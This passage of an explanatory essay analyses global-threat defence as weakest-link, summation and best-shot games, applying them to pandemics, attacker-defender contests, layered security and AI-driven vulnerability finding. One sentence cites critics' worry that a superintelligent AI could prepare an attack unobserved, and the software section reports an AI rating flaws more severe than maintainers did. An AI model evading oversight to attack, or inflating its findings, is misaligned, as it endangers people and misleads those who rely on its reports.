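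Better-shot tasks have the opposite problem, too many equilibria. Cornes and Hartley show that, for a standard type of preferences and a large enough r, if there is an equilibrium in which three countries contribute, it is also an equilibrium for any one or two of them to contribute without the rest. The smaller group also provides more protection. As r rises further, only the equilibria with a single contributor remain, and every country would prefer that another country be the contributor.

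A gift can settle which country does the work. Suppose two countries face a best-shot task, each with an income of 8, and satisfaction is calculated as before. Without a gift, one country spends 4 on protection and gets a satisfaction of 16, while the free rider gets 32. If the country that expects to do the work gives 4 to the other instead, the other becomes rich enough that it will always prefer to do the work itself. It spends 6 and gets 36, and the giver gets 24, so both are better off than without the gift.

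### What a leader can add

Arce and Sandler show that a leader can sometimes improve on every equilibrium by controlling who knows what, without using money or force. In their weaker-link example, each of two countries supplies 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. Without a leader, one country supplies one unit and the other supplies none, for payoffs of 1 and 3 respectively. If both supplied 2 units, each would get 4, but either could then get 4.5 by cutting back to 1.

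Suppose a leader picks one of three plans at random. In one plan both countries supply 2 units, and in each of the remaining two, one country supplies 2 and the other supplies 1. The leader tells each country only its own part. A country told to supply 1 unit knows that the other has been told to supply 2, so it does best by obeying. A country told to supply 2 doesn't know whether the other is supplying 1 or 2, and its expected payoff is 3.25 whether it supplies 0, 1 or 2 units. So neither country gains by disobeying, and each gets 3.67 on average, more than even the free rider got before.

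The arrangement is fragile, because a country told to supply 2 units is exactly indifferent between doing so and supplying nothing. If a unit cost slightly more than 2, that country would do better by supplying nothing. The example proves that leadership can help in principle, but an actual treaty would need a larger margin.

For better-shot goods, Arce and Sandler recommend small clubs. In their example with three countries, the total payoff is 22 when two countries supply 2 units each and the third supplies nothing, and 21 when all three supply 2. They do not recommend clubs for weaker-link goods, where the countries left outside would reduce everyone's benefit.

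### Thresholds

Some efforts achieve nothing until they reach a threshold. *COVID-19 Activities* gives the example of a lockdown that ends while existing cases are still contagious, so the virus starts spreading again. A threshold affects how much safety a given level of protection provides, not how contributions combine to produce that protection. It can therefore occur with any of the rules, and the Vienna experiment combined it with both summation and weakest link.

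When contributions add up, a threshold can remove the temptation to free ride. Suppose ten defenders need 10 units in total, anything less is useless, and success is worth 4 units to each of them. If each supplies 1 unit, nobody will cut back, because that would save at most 1 unit and lose 4. But supplying nothing is also an equilibrium, since a lone defender would have to supply all 10 units for a benefit worth 4. The defenders therefore have to trust each other, much as they do in a weakest-link task.

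### A test for classifying a task

One can classify a real task by asking what would happen if a defender stopped, and whether anyone would be safer if a defender did more than the others.

| | Weakest link | Summation | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| If one defender stops, can another make up the loss? | No | Yes | Yes, and there is no loss unless the leading defender stopped |
| At what cost? | No amount of its own usual work is enough | The same amount of effort | The whole of the leading effort |
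| Does effort beyond the others' level help anyone? | No | Yes, as much as any other effort | Yes, and no other effort does |

The effort needed to make up a loss also helps to place intermediate cases. Suppose three defenders contribute 5 units each and one drops to 4. To restore the old level of protection, one of the others must add 1.67 units if r is −1, 1 unit if r is 1, and 0.83 units if r is 2. If the defender drops to 2 instead and r is −1, no amount of effort by one other defender can restore the old level.

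The answers depend on what counts as success, so one has to define success before asking the questions. Much of the disagreement about pandemics comes from failing to do so.

### Preventing laboratory escapes and misuse

Economists who studied COVID-19 disagreed about whether a pandemic has one structure or several. Brown and Susskind (2020), in *International cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, argue that controlling an infectious disease involves many tasks, which combine countries' efforts in different ways. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, argue that all measures to contain the virus are weakest-link, including social distancing, masks, contact-tracing apps and eventually vaccination. Deciding who is right requires examining the stages of a pandemic one at a time.

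The earliest stage is keeping dangerous pathogens inside laboratories and away from people who would misuse them. If one laboratory neglects its filters and locks, extra precautions at another cannot make up for it. This puts the task near the weakest-link end of the scale.

The origin of COVID-19 is disputed. *COVID-19 Activities* follows the view that it began at a market in Wuhan in December 2019, while others suspect a laboratory in the same city. Either way, a failure of prevention in one place was enough to expose the whole world. By December 2022, countries had recorded about 652 million infections and 6.65 million deaths.

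But laboratory safety is only partly a weakest-link task, because accidents at different laboratories are largely independent and their risks add up. Suppose 99 laboratories each have a 0.01 percent chance of a serious escape in a given year, and one has a 5 percent chance. The chance of at least one escape is 5.9 percent. Halving the risk at the worst laboratory lowers this to 3.5 percent, while halving it at all 99 others lowers it only to 5.5 percent. The worst laboratory matters most here because it is much riskier than the rest. If all 100 were equally risky, improving any one of them would do little.

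An escape also doesn't always become a pandemic. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, and health authorities stopped it each time. Misuse is closer to a pure weakest link than accidents are, since someone looking for a dangerous pathogen can choose the laboratory with the weakest security.

### Early detection

Early detection is a better-shot task. The first good alarm is worth the most because every country can act on it. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa and Botswana reported the variant that became known as Omicron, and governments everywhere had the warning within days. A second report of the same variant adds less, though it can confirm the first and show how far the virus has spread.

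Coverage matters because nobody knows where the next pathogen will appear. Suppose each monitoring site has an independent 20 percent chance of noticing a new virus in a given week. The chance that at least one site notices it that week is 89 percent with ten sites and 99 percent with twenty. *Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks* (St-Onge, Davis and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar pattern in a much more detailed model that simulates testing the wastewater of arriving aircraft for respiratory diseases. A network of 10 to 20 well-chosen sites can work as a global early warning system. The choice of sites matters because a network can have blind spots.

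A few capable countries could therefore provide much of the world's early warning. In *A multi-scale model to evaluate airport wastewater surveillance and ICU genomic monitoring*, Reddy, Tsui and colleagues (2026) consider sequencing pathogens from patients in intensive care as well as testing airport wastewater.

Other authors give surveillance different labels. Brown and Susskind call it a threshold good, because the world can understand how a virus is spreading only once enough countries are tracking it. *COVID-19 Activities* lists tracking outbreaks as weakest link but identifying a new virus or variant as best shot. These labels conflict less than they seem to, because identifying a virus and tracking its spread are different tasks. One laboratory can identify a new virus, but it cannot count cases in a country that doesn't test.

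If identifying a new virus is a best-shot task, each country might wait for another to do it. *COVID-19 Activities* models this with a cost of 10 to the country that identifies the virus, a benefit of 15 to every country, and a loss of 20 to every country if nobody does it. With six identical countries that cannot consult each other, Diekmann's formula for the volunteer's dilemma gives a 22 percent chance that nobody acts. That estimate is probably too high, because the country where people are falling ill has an urgent reason to find out why. Chinese scientists, for example, published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, within weeks of the first known cases.

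Many governments responded to the Omicron report by banning flights from southern Africa. The countries that had raised the alarm were harmed by the bans, while everybody else benefited from the warning. This gives the next country a reason not to report what it finds, and better equipment alone will not change that.

### Containing an outbreak

The weakest-link label is most plausible, and most disputed, at the containment stage. A country that lets the virus spread exposes its neighbors, whose own tests and masks do nothing to stop transmission inside that country. Brown and Susskind also call this stage weakest-link, citing a WHO finding that almost 30 percent of countries had no national plan for responding to COVID-19.

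Caparrós and Finus expected coordination to go badly. They model the minimum-effort game with players who sometimes make mistakes, and find that each player chooses the lowest effort more than 99 percent of the time. They consider such mistakes realistic for governments, since several changed their strategies as the pandemic went on.

Under a pure weakest-link rule, however, every country would have been equally protected, and they clearly were not. New Zealand closed its border, stopped the virus from spreading at home in 2020, and had vaccinated most of its people by the time the virus spread widely there in 2022. Its extra effort helped it even though other countries had failed, which can happen under a weaker-link rule but not under a pure weakest-link one. Caparrós and Finus doubt that countries can isolate themselves for long in such a connected world. New Zealand did so for long enough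 to vaccinate most of its people, but few countries are remote islands, and closing the border was expensive.

Medical equipment has another structure. Masks, ventilators and spare hospital beds add up, and because outbreaks peak at different times in different countries, a shared stockpile could serve one country after another. *COVID-19 Activities* compares such a stockpile to insurance. But two hospitals cannot use the same ventilator at once, so when many countries needed equipment at the same time in 2020, they banned exports and bid against each other.

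### Designing a vaccine

Brown and Susskind call vaccine discovery a best-shot task, as does *COVID-19 Activities*. One good design can protect people everywhere, but half-finished designs don't add up to a working vaccine. If the leading team had stopped, another team could have replaced it only by producing a complete vaccine of its own.

COVID-19 also showed why better-shot may be the more accurate label. The mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making a piece of the virus, were the most effective. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was less effective, but it required fewer doses, could be stored at warmer temperatures, and suited some people who could not take an mRNA vaccine. *COVID-19 Activities* also counts Russia's Sputnik V and China's Sinopharm vaccines as useful additions.

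The sources disagree more about whether the world needed so many vaccine programs. *COVID-19 Activities* describes the separate American, Chinese and Russian efforts as duplication, and recommends that countries pool or coordinate their work. Brown and Susskind also want cooperation, but with countries exploring several vaccines at once, since most attempts will fail and a single success is enough. Their argument is stronger for early 2020, when nobody could know which designs would work. Some of the later programs are harder to defend as insurance for the world, although they gave their own countries a supply that no foreign government could cut off.

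An inventor can withhold a vaccine design, so designing one is a best-shot task for the whole world only if the inventor shares the result. Each factory adds to the total number of doses, so production is a summation task. Doses are private goods, because two people cannot use the same one, and without an agreement on distribution the richest buyers get them first.

### Vaccinating enough people

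Within a population that mixes freely, vaccinations add up. If one clinic closes, another can restore the total by vaccinating the same number of extra people. The total also has a threshold, given by the same formula as for polio, 1 − 1/R₀. When R₀ is 3, the threshold is 67 percent. For measles, which is much more contagious, *Vaccination ethics* puts it at 95 percent.

Vaccination is useful even below the threshold at which an outbreak starts to shrink. With an R₀ of 3 and half the population immune, each case leads to 1.5 others instead of 3, so the disease spreads more slowly. The vaccinated people are also protected.

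The share of people who must be vaccinated to reach herd immunity can also rise out of reach. If a vaccine prevents only 80 percent of infections, that share rises from 67 to 83 percent. If a new variant then raises R₀ to 6, the required share is 104 percent, so vaccination alone cannot stop the spread. *The herd-immunity threshold must be updated for multi-vaccine strategies and multiple variants* argues for revising the simple formula to account for such changes. *COVID-19 Activities* reports that during the pandemic, new variants escaped the vaccines' antibodies and reinfected people who had recovered, which ended hopes of herd immunity for the time being.

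The total can be misleading if people do not mix evenly. Eslava-Schmalbach, Rosero and Garzón-Orjuela (2021), in *Global control of COVID-19*, point out that the course of an epidemic also depends on how often infected and susceptible people meet. Suppose everyone in one town is immune, but only 34 percent of people in another town of the same size are. Overall immunity is 67 percent, but if the towns rarely mix and R₀ is 3, each case in the second town still leads to about two more. Vaccination is a summation task within each town, but stopping the disease in both depends on the town with lower coverage.

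Vaccination varied widely between countries. By the time more than a billion people had received a COVID-19 vaccine, only 2 percent of them were in Africa, which *Can Africa achieve herd immunity?* attributes to weak distribution and refrigeration and to reluctance to be vaccinated. Caparrós and Finus and *COVID-19 Activities* both treat worldwide vaccination as a weakest-link task. That is right for eradication and partly right for preventing new variants, which can arise wherever the virus is spreading widely. But to prevent deaths at home, a country gets most of the benefit from vaccinating its own people, whatever happens elsewhere.

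The aim also affects who will pay for the countries that cannot vaccinate everyone themselves. In one example from *COVID-19 Activities*, vaccination costs 5 per country, and four poor countries need help. A rich country would spend 25 to vaccinate itself and all four. It would do this alone if it valued worldwide protection at 28, but not at 7. A government that cares only about deaths at home will value worldwide protection less than one that fears the next variant, and is more likely to leave others to pay.

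Brown and Susskind are therefore closer to the truth than Caparrós and Finus. An aggregation rule describes one stage of a task under one definition of success, and seldom a whole threat. Asteroid defense also has separate stages, search and deflection. This matters for budgets because money for the world's best vaccine team does nothing about a careless laboratory or a district without refrigerators. The countries that need to cooperate can also change within a single pandemic. In 2020 the world depended on a few laboratories to design a vaccine, and a year later it depended on whether health workers in the poorest countries could get it.

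## When an attacker chooses where to strike

An enemy can seek out the country with the weakest defenses, whereas an asteroid strikes at random. Suppose that nine of ten regions have strong defenses and the tenth has none. A random threat hits the undefended region a tenth of the time, but an attacker that knows which region is undefended can hit it every time, however well the other nine have prepared.

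Regions like these are zones, which lie side by side and must all hold. If one breach is enough for the attacker, the defender has a weakest-link task and the attacker has a best-shot one. Chowdhury et al. (2016) describe terrorist groups and the intelligence agencies that oppose them in these terms. The Irish Republican Army made the same point after its bomb in a Brighton hotel failed to kill the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, in 1984. *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2012) quotes its statement: "We only have to be lucky once."

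### Many fronts and one attacker

*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad 2007) models a defender that must hold every front against an attacker that needs to win only one. Each side chooses how much effort to put into each front, and its chance of winning a front equals its share of the total effort there. A defender that puts in 3 units of effort against the attacker's 1 therefore holds that front 75 percent of the time. For given efforts, the result at each front is independent of the results at the others.

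*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) proves that this contest has only one equilibrium and gives formulas for it. If the defender values success five times as much as the attacker does and there are at most six fronts, both sides spread their effort evenly, and the defender puts five times as much effort as the attacker into each front. The table shows the results.

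| Number of fronts | Chance that a given front holds | Chance that all hold | Defender's payoff, as a share of the value of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% | 69% |
| 2 | 83% | 69% | 46% |
| 4 | 83% | 48% | 16% |
| 6 | 83% | 33% | 0% |

With six fronts, the defender still wins five fights out of six, but its effort costs as much as its chance of overall success is worth, so its payoff is zero. Clark and Konrad find that, with enough fronts, this happens even if the defender has an advantage at every front. For example, if the defender's effort cost half as much, its payoff would reach zero at eleven fronts instead of six.

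Beyond that point, the defender sometimes gives up. With ten fronts and the original costs, it makes no effort 44 percent of the time. When it fights, it has a 90 percent chance of holding each front and a 35 percent chance of holding all ten. The chance of holding all ten is just high enough to justify the effort, so the defender does equally well by fighting or surrendering.

A halfhearted defense of every front would be worse than a full defense or surrender. A defender that spent enough to hold each of ten fronts half the time would hold all ten less than once in a thousand attempts. But the defender cannot always surrender, because an attacker that expected no resistance would spend almost nothing, and the defender could then win by spending only a little.

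#### Do people behave this way?

Kovenock and colleagues tested the theory on 96 students at Purdue University. An attacker and a defender fought over four targets. Success was worth 200 tokens to the defender and either 40 or 80 to the attacker. Some rounds used Clark and Konrad's rule, which involves luck. In others, whoever spent more on a target always won it.

When luck helps decide who wins a target, the attacker should spread its effort over all four, because the first few tokens spent on any target add the most to its chance of winning there. When the higher spender always wins, the attacker should pick one target at random and vary how many tokens it spends there. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) compares this strategy to guerrilla warfare.

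The students preferred guerrilla warfare under both rules. More than half the time, attackers hit at most one target, even when luck mattered. This seems to have cost them money. Excluding extreme overspending, attackers with the smaller prize would have earned an average of 3.8 tokens by hitting one target and 6.7 by hitting all four.

Defenders did sometimes give up, but less often than predicted. When the attacker's prize was 80 and the higher spender always won, they left all four targets open 30 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 37.5 percent. When luck affected who won, they did so 12 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 17 percent. A government would find it harder to abandon its defenses openly than a student does in a game worth about $25, but it might do something similar by deciding that defending against a threat is hopeless and spending its money elsewhere.

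### What a fixed budget can protect

In Clark and Konrad's contest, each side can spend as much as it thinks victory is worth. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead give both sides fixed budgets. The defender has a budget X, the attacker has a budget Y, and there are n gaps to guard. At each gap, the side that spends more wins, and the defender wins ties. In equilibrium, the chance that every gap holds is

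1 − nY/(2X) if X is at least nY

X/(2nY) if X is less than nY

The table gives the results for a defender with ten times the attacker's budget (X = 10 and Y = 1). The last column uses a related formula for a defender that wants to save as many targets as possible but doesn't need to save them all.

| Number of gaps | Chance that every gap holds | Average share of targets saved if each counts separately |
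|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 95% |
| 20 | 25% | 95% |

A defender that must hold n gaps does as badly as it would at a single gap if the attacker had n times the resources. To keep a 75 percent chance of holding every gap, it needs 10 units of resources for five gaps, 20 for ten and 40 for twenty.

The last column shows that the number of targets matters only if one loss ruins everything. Arce and colleagues give two reasons why one loss might. The targets may be parts of one system, such as a power grid, or the public may judge a government by whether it stops every attack. For civilization as a whole, the best reason is that some kinds of damage spread. Unlike a bomb, a pandemic that starts in one city can reach all the others.

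#### How each side plays

With five gaps, the defender picks a random amount between 0 and 4 and puts that same amount on every gap. The attacker does nothing half the time. The other half, it picks one gap at random and spends a random amount between 0 and 4 on it. Half of these attacks succeed, so the system fails 25 percent of the time.

Neither side can improve on this. Every gap has the same protection, so a force of 3 that fails at one would fail at all of them, and the attacker gains nothing by trying a second. The defender has no reason to favor one gap, because the attacker is equally likely to strike any of them.

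With twenty gaps, the defender leaves everything open half the time, and otherwise puts a random amount between 0 and 2 on every gap. Spreading the money more thinly would be worse. If the defender protected all twenty gaps every time, with a random amount between 0 and 1, an attacker could always get in by spending 1 unit on a single gap.

Kovenock and colleagues suggest that periods of intense terrorism may be rare because terrorists strategically hold back, rather than because they lack resources. If so, a year with few attacks is only weak evidence that the defenses are good.

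The defender's strategy depends on secrecy. If the attacker with a budget of 1 could see how much protection the five gaps had on each occasion, it could wait for weak days and get in 71 percent of the time instead of 25 percent. Arce and colleagues argue that defenders can usually prevent this by hiding their resources or moving them quickly. Their argument is more plausible for patrols than for walls.

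#### Budgets that bind only on average

The formula assumes that each side must keep to its budget only on average. The defender with 10 units and five gaps sometimes uses 20, and the attacker with 1 unit sometimes uses 4. Paarporn and Marden explain that this assumption makes the mathematics much easier. They also find that it gives nearly the same results as strict budgets when each target counts separately and there are at least ten of them.

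When every gap must hold, however, the assumption can change the answer substantially. If the attacker could never spend more than 1 unit at a time, a defender with 10 units could put 1 unit on each of ten gaps and never lose, whereas the formula gives it only a 50 percent chance. The formula suits an attacker that can save up for months and choose when to strike, but it underestimates the defender's chances against one that can never gather more than a small force.

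#### Defenses that work against several attacks

An attacker may also choose among different kinds of attack on the same system, and some defenses work against more than one kind. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) extends the model to cover this. Suppose an attacker has 1 unit for each of two kinds of attack. The defender has 8 units that work only against the first kind and 2 that work only against the second. By the paper's formula, the system holds 69 percent of the time. If all 10 units worked equally well against both kinds, the defender could divide them evenly, and the system would hold 80 percent of the time. Flexible defenses are therefore worth paying extra for when the attacker can choose its method.

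### Pushing the attacker onto a neighbor

If each zone has its own defender, an intelligent attacker gives the defenders a reason to compete with each other. A household that installs a visible alarm, for example, may send the burglar next door.

*Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) analyzes this competition. In its simplest model, each defender has one target and chooses the probability of protecting it. The attacker observes these probabilities and strikes the least protected target, choosing at random if there is a tie.

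Suppose ten defenders each own a target worth 4 to them, and full protection for a target costs 1. If everybody has 50 percent protection, each has a one-in-ten chance of being attacked. Any of them can divert the attack to somebody else by paying slightly more for 51 percent protection. The others then have the same reason to raise theirs, and the only equilibrium is for all ten to buy full protection. Together they spend 10 to prevent a single attack that would have cost 4. A hundred defenders would spend 100 to prevent the same loss.

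This is the reverse of free riding. Each defender's effort makes the others less safe, so each does too much.

If guaranteed protection cost 5 instead of 1, there would be no equilibrium. As protection rose, it would eventually cost more than the target was worth, and one defender would do better to drop out and accept the attack. The others could then cut their protection, and they would start outbidding each other again from a low level. Lou and colleagues find that the closest thing to a stable outcome is 80 percent protection for everyone.

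The simplest model probably exaggerates the waste, because it assumes that the attacker will always strike somewhere, whereas strong protection everywhere might deter a real attacker. In a more general version, Lou and colleagues find that the waste relative to the optimum has a fixed limit, however many defenders there are. All of these results come from theory, not from records of real attacks.

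#### When the damage spreads

A defender gains less from diverting an attacker to another target if damage can spread back from it. Lou and colleagues add this kind of spread to their model, as when a failure passes through a power grid. Each defender's protection then makes the attacker more likely to choose the others, but it also makes damage less likely to reach them from the protected target.

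In simulations on several networks, including real power grids, dividing the network among more owners led to more overspending when damage rarely spread. When damage spread easily, dividing the network among a moderate number of owners led to serious underspending, but dividing it among a great many could bring spending close to the optimum. This is probably because, with very many owners, the incentive to push the attacker away grows strong enough to offset each owner's neglect of its neighbors.

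Airline baggage can carry risk from one defender to another. Arce and colleagues cite the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988. They report that it was in a bag that another airline had first screened in Malta. Carefully inspecting its own passengers' luggage does not protect an airline from a bag that someone else failed to check. An airline that doesn't trust others to inspect bags therefore has less reason to inspect its own, just as mistrust discourages effort in other weakest-link tasks.

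The worst threats to civilization tend to spread beyond the place where they start. A country with excellent laboratory security may lead a terrorist to steal a pathogen elsewhere, but the resulting pandemic could still reach that country. For threats that spread, too little effort is therefore a bigger worry than too much. When an attack harms only the place it hits, governments may well waste money diverting attacks to one another.

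### Layers reverse the odds

Each additional zone gives the attacker another chance to succeed. Layers lie one behind another, so the attacker must pass them all, and each one gives the defender another chance to stop the attack. The table compares good zones with mediocre layers, assuming that successes and failures are independent and that the attacker tries every zone.

| Number | All zones hold, if each holds 95% of the time | Layers stop the attack, if each stops 50% |
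|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 75% |
| 5 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 60% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.9999% |

Five layers that each fail half the time are much safer than five zones that each fail one time in twenty. Many systems combine layers and zones. Paarporn and Marden describe a network where a message can take any of three routes, each passing through four points. If each point holds 95 percent of the time, a given route stays open 81 percent of the time, but at least one of the three stays open 99.4 percent of the time.

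These figures treat the strength of each layer as fixed. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, let both sides choose how much to spend on each layer. The paper measures a defender's exposure by adding 1/m for every zone, where m is the number of layers in that zone. If the defender values success ten times as much as the attacker does and has five zones, its payoff is 50 percent of the value of success with one layer in each zone, 75 percent with two, and 90 percent with five.

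Layers help the defender so much because the attacker must commit resources to every layer of the zone it attacks, while the defender needs to guard at most one layer in each zone, as long as the attacker cannot predict which. This advantage would be much smaller if the same tool or trick got the attacker through every layer.

### The attacker's dilemma

Some security specialists think people exaggerate the advantage an attacker gets from needing only one success. A serious attack often has many steps, and the defender may need to notice only one of them. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and each has an independent 20 percent chance of raising the alarm. The attacker completes all ten unnoticed only 11 percent of the time. In this situation, which specialists call the attacker's dilemma, the attacker has the weakest-link task and the defender has the best-shot one.

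Large plots are particularly likely to leak. If 50 people know about one, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of giving it away, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them will.

Detection can also deter attacks. Suppose that an undetected attack would gain the attacker 10, while a detected one would gain nothing and cost the attacker 90. The attacker would then lose on average if the chance of detection were above 10 percent. If the penalty were only 10, the chance would have to be above 50 percent. Keeping detection methods secret can help defenders, because an attacker then cannot tell how large the risk is.

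But the alarm has to come in time. A defender who notices an intruder at the third of ten steps can stop the attack, but cannot undo the release of a pathogen by detecting it afterward. Deterrence also requires that the defender survive, identify the attacker and be able to punish it. It does not work on attackers who act out of spite and don't care what happens to them. Critics of the argument add that a superintelligent AI might prepare an attack unobserved, then use a weapon nobody had foreseen.

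### When layers fail together

Common-cause failures threaten layers and alarms just as they threaten repeated attempts at a best-shot task. For example, if a building's alarms, cameras and electronic locks share one power supply, a power cut disables them all at once.

Suppose again that five layers each stop 50 percent of attacks, but a shared fault disables all five a tenth of the time. Together they stop 88 percent of attacks instead of 97 percent. Adding five more layers with the same fault raises this only to 90 percent, while halving the time the fault is present raises it to 93 percent with the original five.

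An intelligent attacker makes this problem worse. Accidental power cuts may be rare, but an attacker who knows about the shared supply can cut it on purpose. The defender should then count the layers as one, even if they have rarely failed together.

#### Skilled attackers

Layers can also fail together without sharing any equipment, because some attackers are better than others. Suppose that each of five layers stops half of all attacks. If the layers succeed or fail independently, the five together stop 97 percent. But if half of the attacks come from amateurs, whom every layer stops, and half from experts, whom no layer stops, the five together stop only 50 percent, the same as any one layer alone. Ordinary antivirus programs and firewalls, for instance, may do very little to stop a government's hackers, even when used together.

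Against such a mixture, one strong layer is better than many weak ones. A single layer that stopped every amateur and 90 percent of the experts would stop 95 percent of attacks. To learn which case they are in, defenders have to test the layers together against experts, because each layer tested separately would stop 50 percent of attacks in either case.

Some safety engineers object to treating this as a choice. They argue that even a very good barrier can fail, so there should always be another behind it. That is sound advice if the second barrier is cheap. But a defender with a limited budget may have to weaken the first barrier to pay for the second. Each added barrier also makes the whole system harder to understand and may give an attacker new openings.

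A defender still has good reasons to spread money across layers. The first improvements to any layer are usually the cheapest, and different layers can use the skills of different people. Even a layer that an expert attacker is sure to get through may slow the attacker down or raise an alarm. The best layer to add is therefore one that takes a different skill to defeat, even if, tested alone, it stops fewer attacks than another copy of the strongest layer would.

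## Software flaws and dangerous AI: which structure applies

A software flaw is a mistake in a program that lets outsiders do things the owner never intended, such as copying a hospital's patient records. To deal with one, somebody has to find it, somebody has to write a fix (a patch), and everyone who runs the program has to install it. These three steps combine people's efforts in different ways. In 2026 AI made the first step much cheaper, which makes it easier to see where delays occur.

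### Finding a flaw

Finding a particular flaw is a best-shot task, because one good report is enough for every user of the program and a second adds very little. The search for flaws in general is closer to summation, like the search for asteroids, because different people examine different programs.

Many people look for software flaws, although in theory people leave best-shot tasks to each other. The CVE catalogue gives each publicly recorded flaw a number. By November 13, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks that searching with AI accounts for most of the 2026 flaws. In one academic test, language models found under 20 percent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an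 opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Part of the growth occurred because more organizations can now issue CVE numbers, so more flaws enter the catalogue, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard. But finders also have private reasons to look for flaws. AI developers can show off their models, and security companies can sell what they learn. These incentives probably explain why free riding has not held back the search.

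The waste is duplication. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, look for flaws with its Mythos model. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings in open-source software. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity reports that the ledger had 2 duplicates in early September and more than 1,600 by November 2, over a fifth of all entries public by then.

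Garrity counts the duplicates against the project and suggests that other people are finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Users are just as safe from a flaw whether Anthropic or someone else fixes it. The bigger concern is that if several defenders can find the same flaw, an attacker probably can too.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish a serious flaw 30 days after reporting it, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45 days. The old deadline was based on the assumption that anyone else was unlikely to find the flaw in the meantime. If attackers have a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw each month, they have a 3 percent chance of finding it within three months. At 20 percent a month, that rises to 49 percent.

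### Writing the fix

Outsiders can suggest a patch, but only a program's maintainers, the people in charge of its code, can add it to the official version. If they stop working, another team can replace them only by taking over the whole program. One good fix serves every user, as in a best-shot task, but only one team can supply it. A fix for one program also doesn't fix the others. A system built from 200 programs depends on 200 teams of maintainers, and an attacker may need only a flaw that the slowest team hasn't fixed yet.

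Most of the findings are stuck here. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compares VulnCheck's review with Anthropic's dashboard, which showed these totals on November 2.

| What had happened | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's search turned up a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm checked it | 6,376 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers published a fix | 629 |

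VulnCheck counts only the 217 findings that the ledger marks as fixed, just 15 more than in early September. The figure of 629 also includes fixes by maintainers who never answered the report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives another 4,866 findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. Even by the higher count, only about one report in eight has led to a patch. However, many reports are recent, and the ledger leaves out any flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco have found and quietly patched in their own products.

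Both of the big drops in the table come at steps that need people. Anthropic says its bottleneck is checking findings by hand. In October it responded with a free scanning service for projects that sign up, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for all the findings. That moves some of the checking from a large company to the maintainers.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, spent hours in May checking five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos and ended up with one flaw of low severity. In November he had 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck's account covers, he had rejected 19 and confirmed six as low severity, and nine were still pending. Anthropic reports that 94.2 percent of its checked findings were valid, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers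 choose not to fix. Curl may not be typical, but it shows that a maintainer can waste a lot of work even when most findings overall are counted as valid.

Since late October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, where attackers can also read them. This saves its maintainers time but removes the secrecy that the disclosure deadlines were supposed to provide.

#### Who free-rides on maintainers

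Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and the people and companies that use their work without contributing are free riders. If a fix takes a maintainer one working day and saves 100,000 users one minute each, the users gain more than 200 working days in total, but the maintainer gets almost none of that benefit. Maintainers often write such fixes anyway, out of pride or a sense of duty, but users cannot count on that when the number of reported flaws suddenly rises.

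Finders can also take advantage of maintainers. A finder gets credit for a discovery, while the maintainer has to work out whether it is real and how much it matters. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Anthropic's Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as critical or high severity, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent of them that way. If nearly every flaw is rated urgent, the ratings no longer help maintainers decide what to fix first.

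Organizations with staff and a direct interest have fixed many more flaws. Many companies pay people to work on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, and its developers patched more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, nearly 30 times the number of patches in the table (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). The comparison is rough because an internal security issue may be much easier to fix than a flaw in someone else's program. But it fits the theory, because Anthropic gets the full benefit of securing its own systems and can assign people to do it.

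Help in kind could relieve maintainers, as it relieved the weak defender on the dike. Anthropic includes a suggested patch with its reports where it can, agrees on a pace before sending a large batch, and offers eligible maintainers six months of free access to Claude. KIberblick's publisher runs a much smaller search, and it checks every finding and attaches evidence before reporting it. By its own count, the publisher has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. This suggests that maintainers can keep up when the finder does more of the checking.

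A shorter deadline puts pressure on maintainers without freeing up any of their time. Anthropic acknowledges this and will agree on a separate timetable for flaws that nobody could fix in 30 or 45 days. If a volunteer misses the deadline, the program's users suffer most of the harm.

### Installing it
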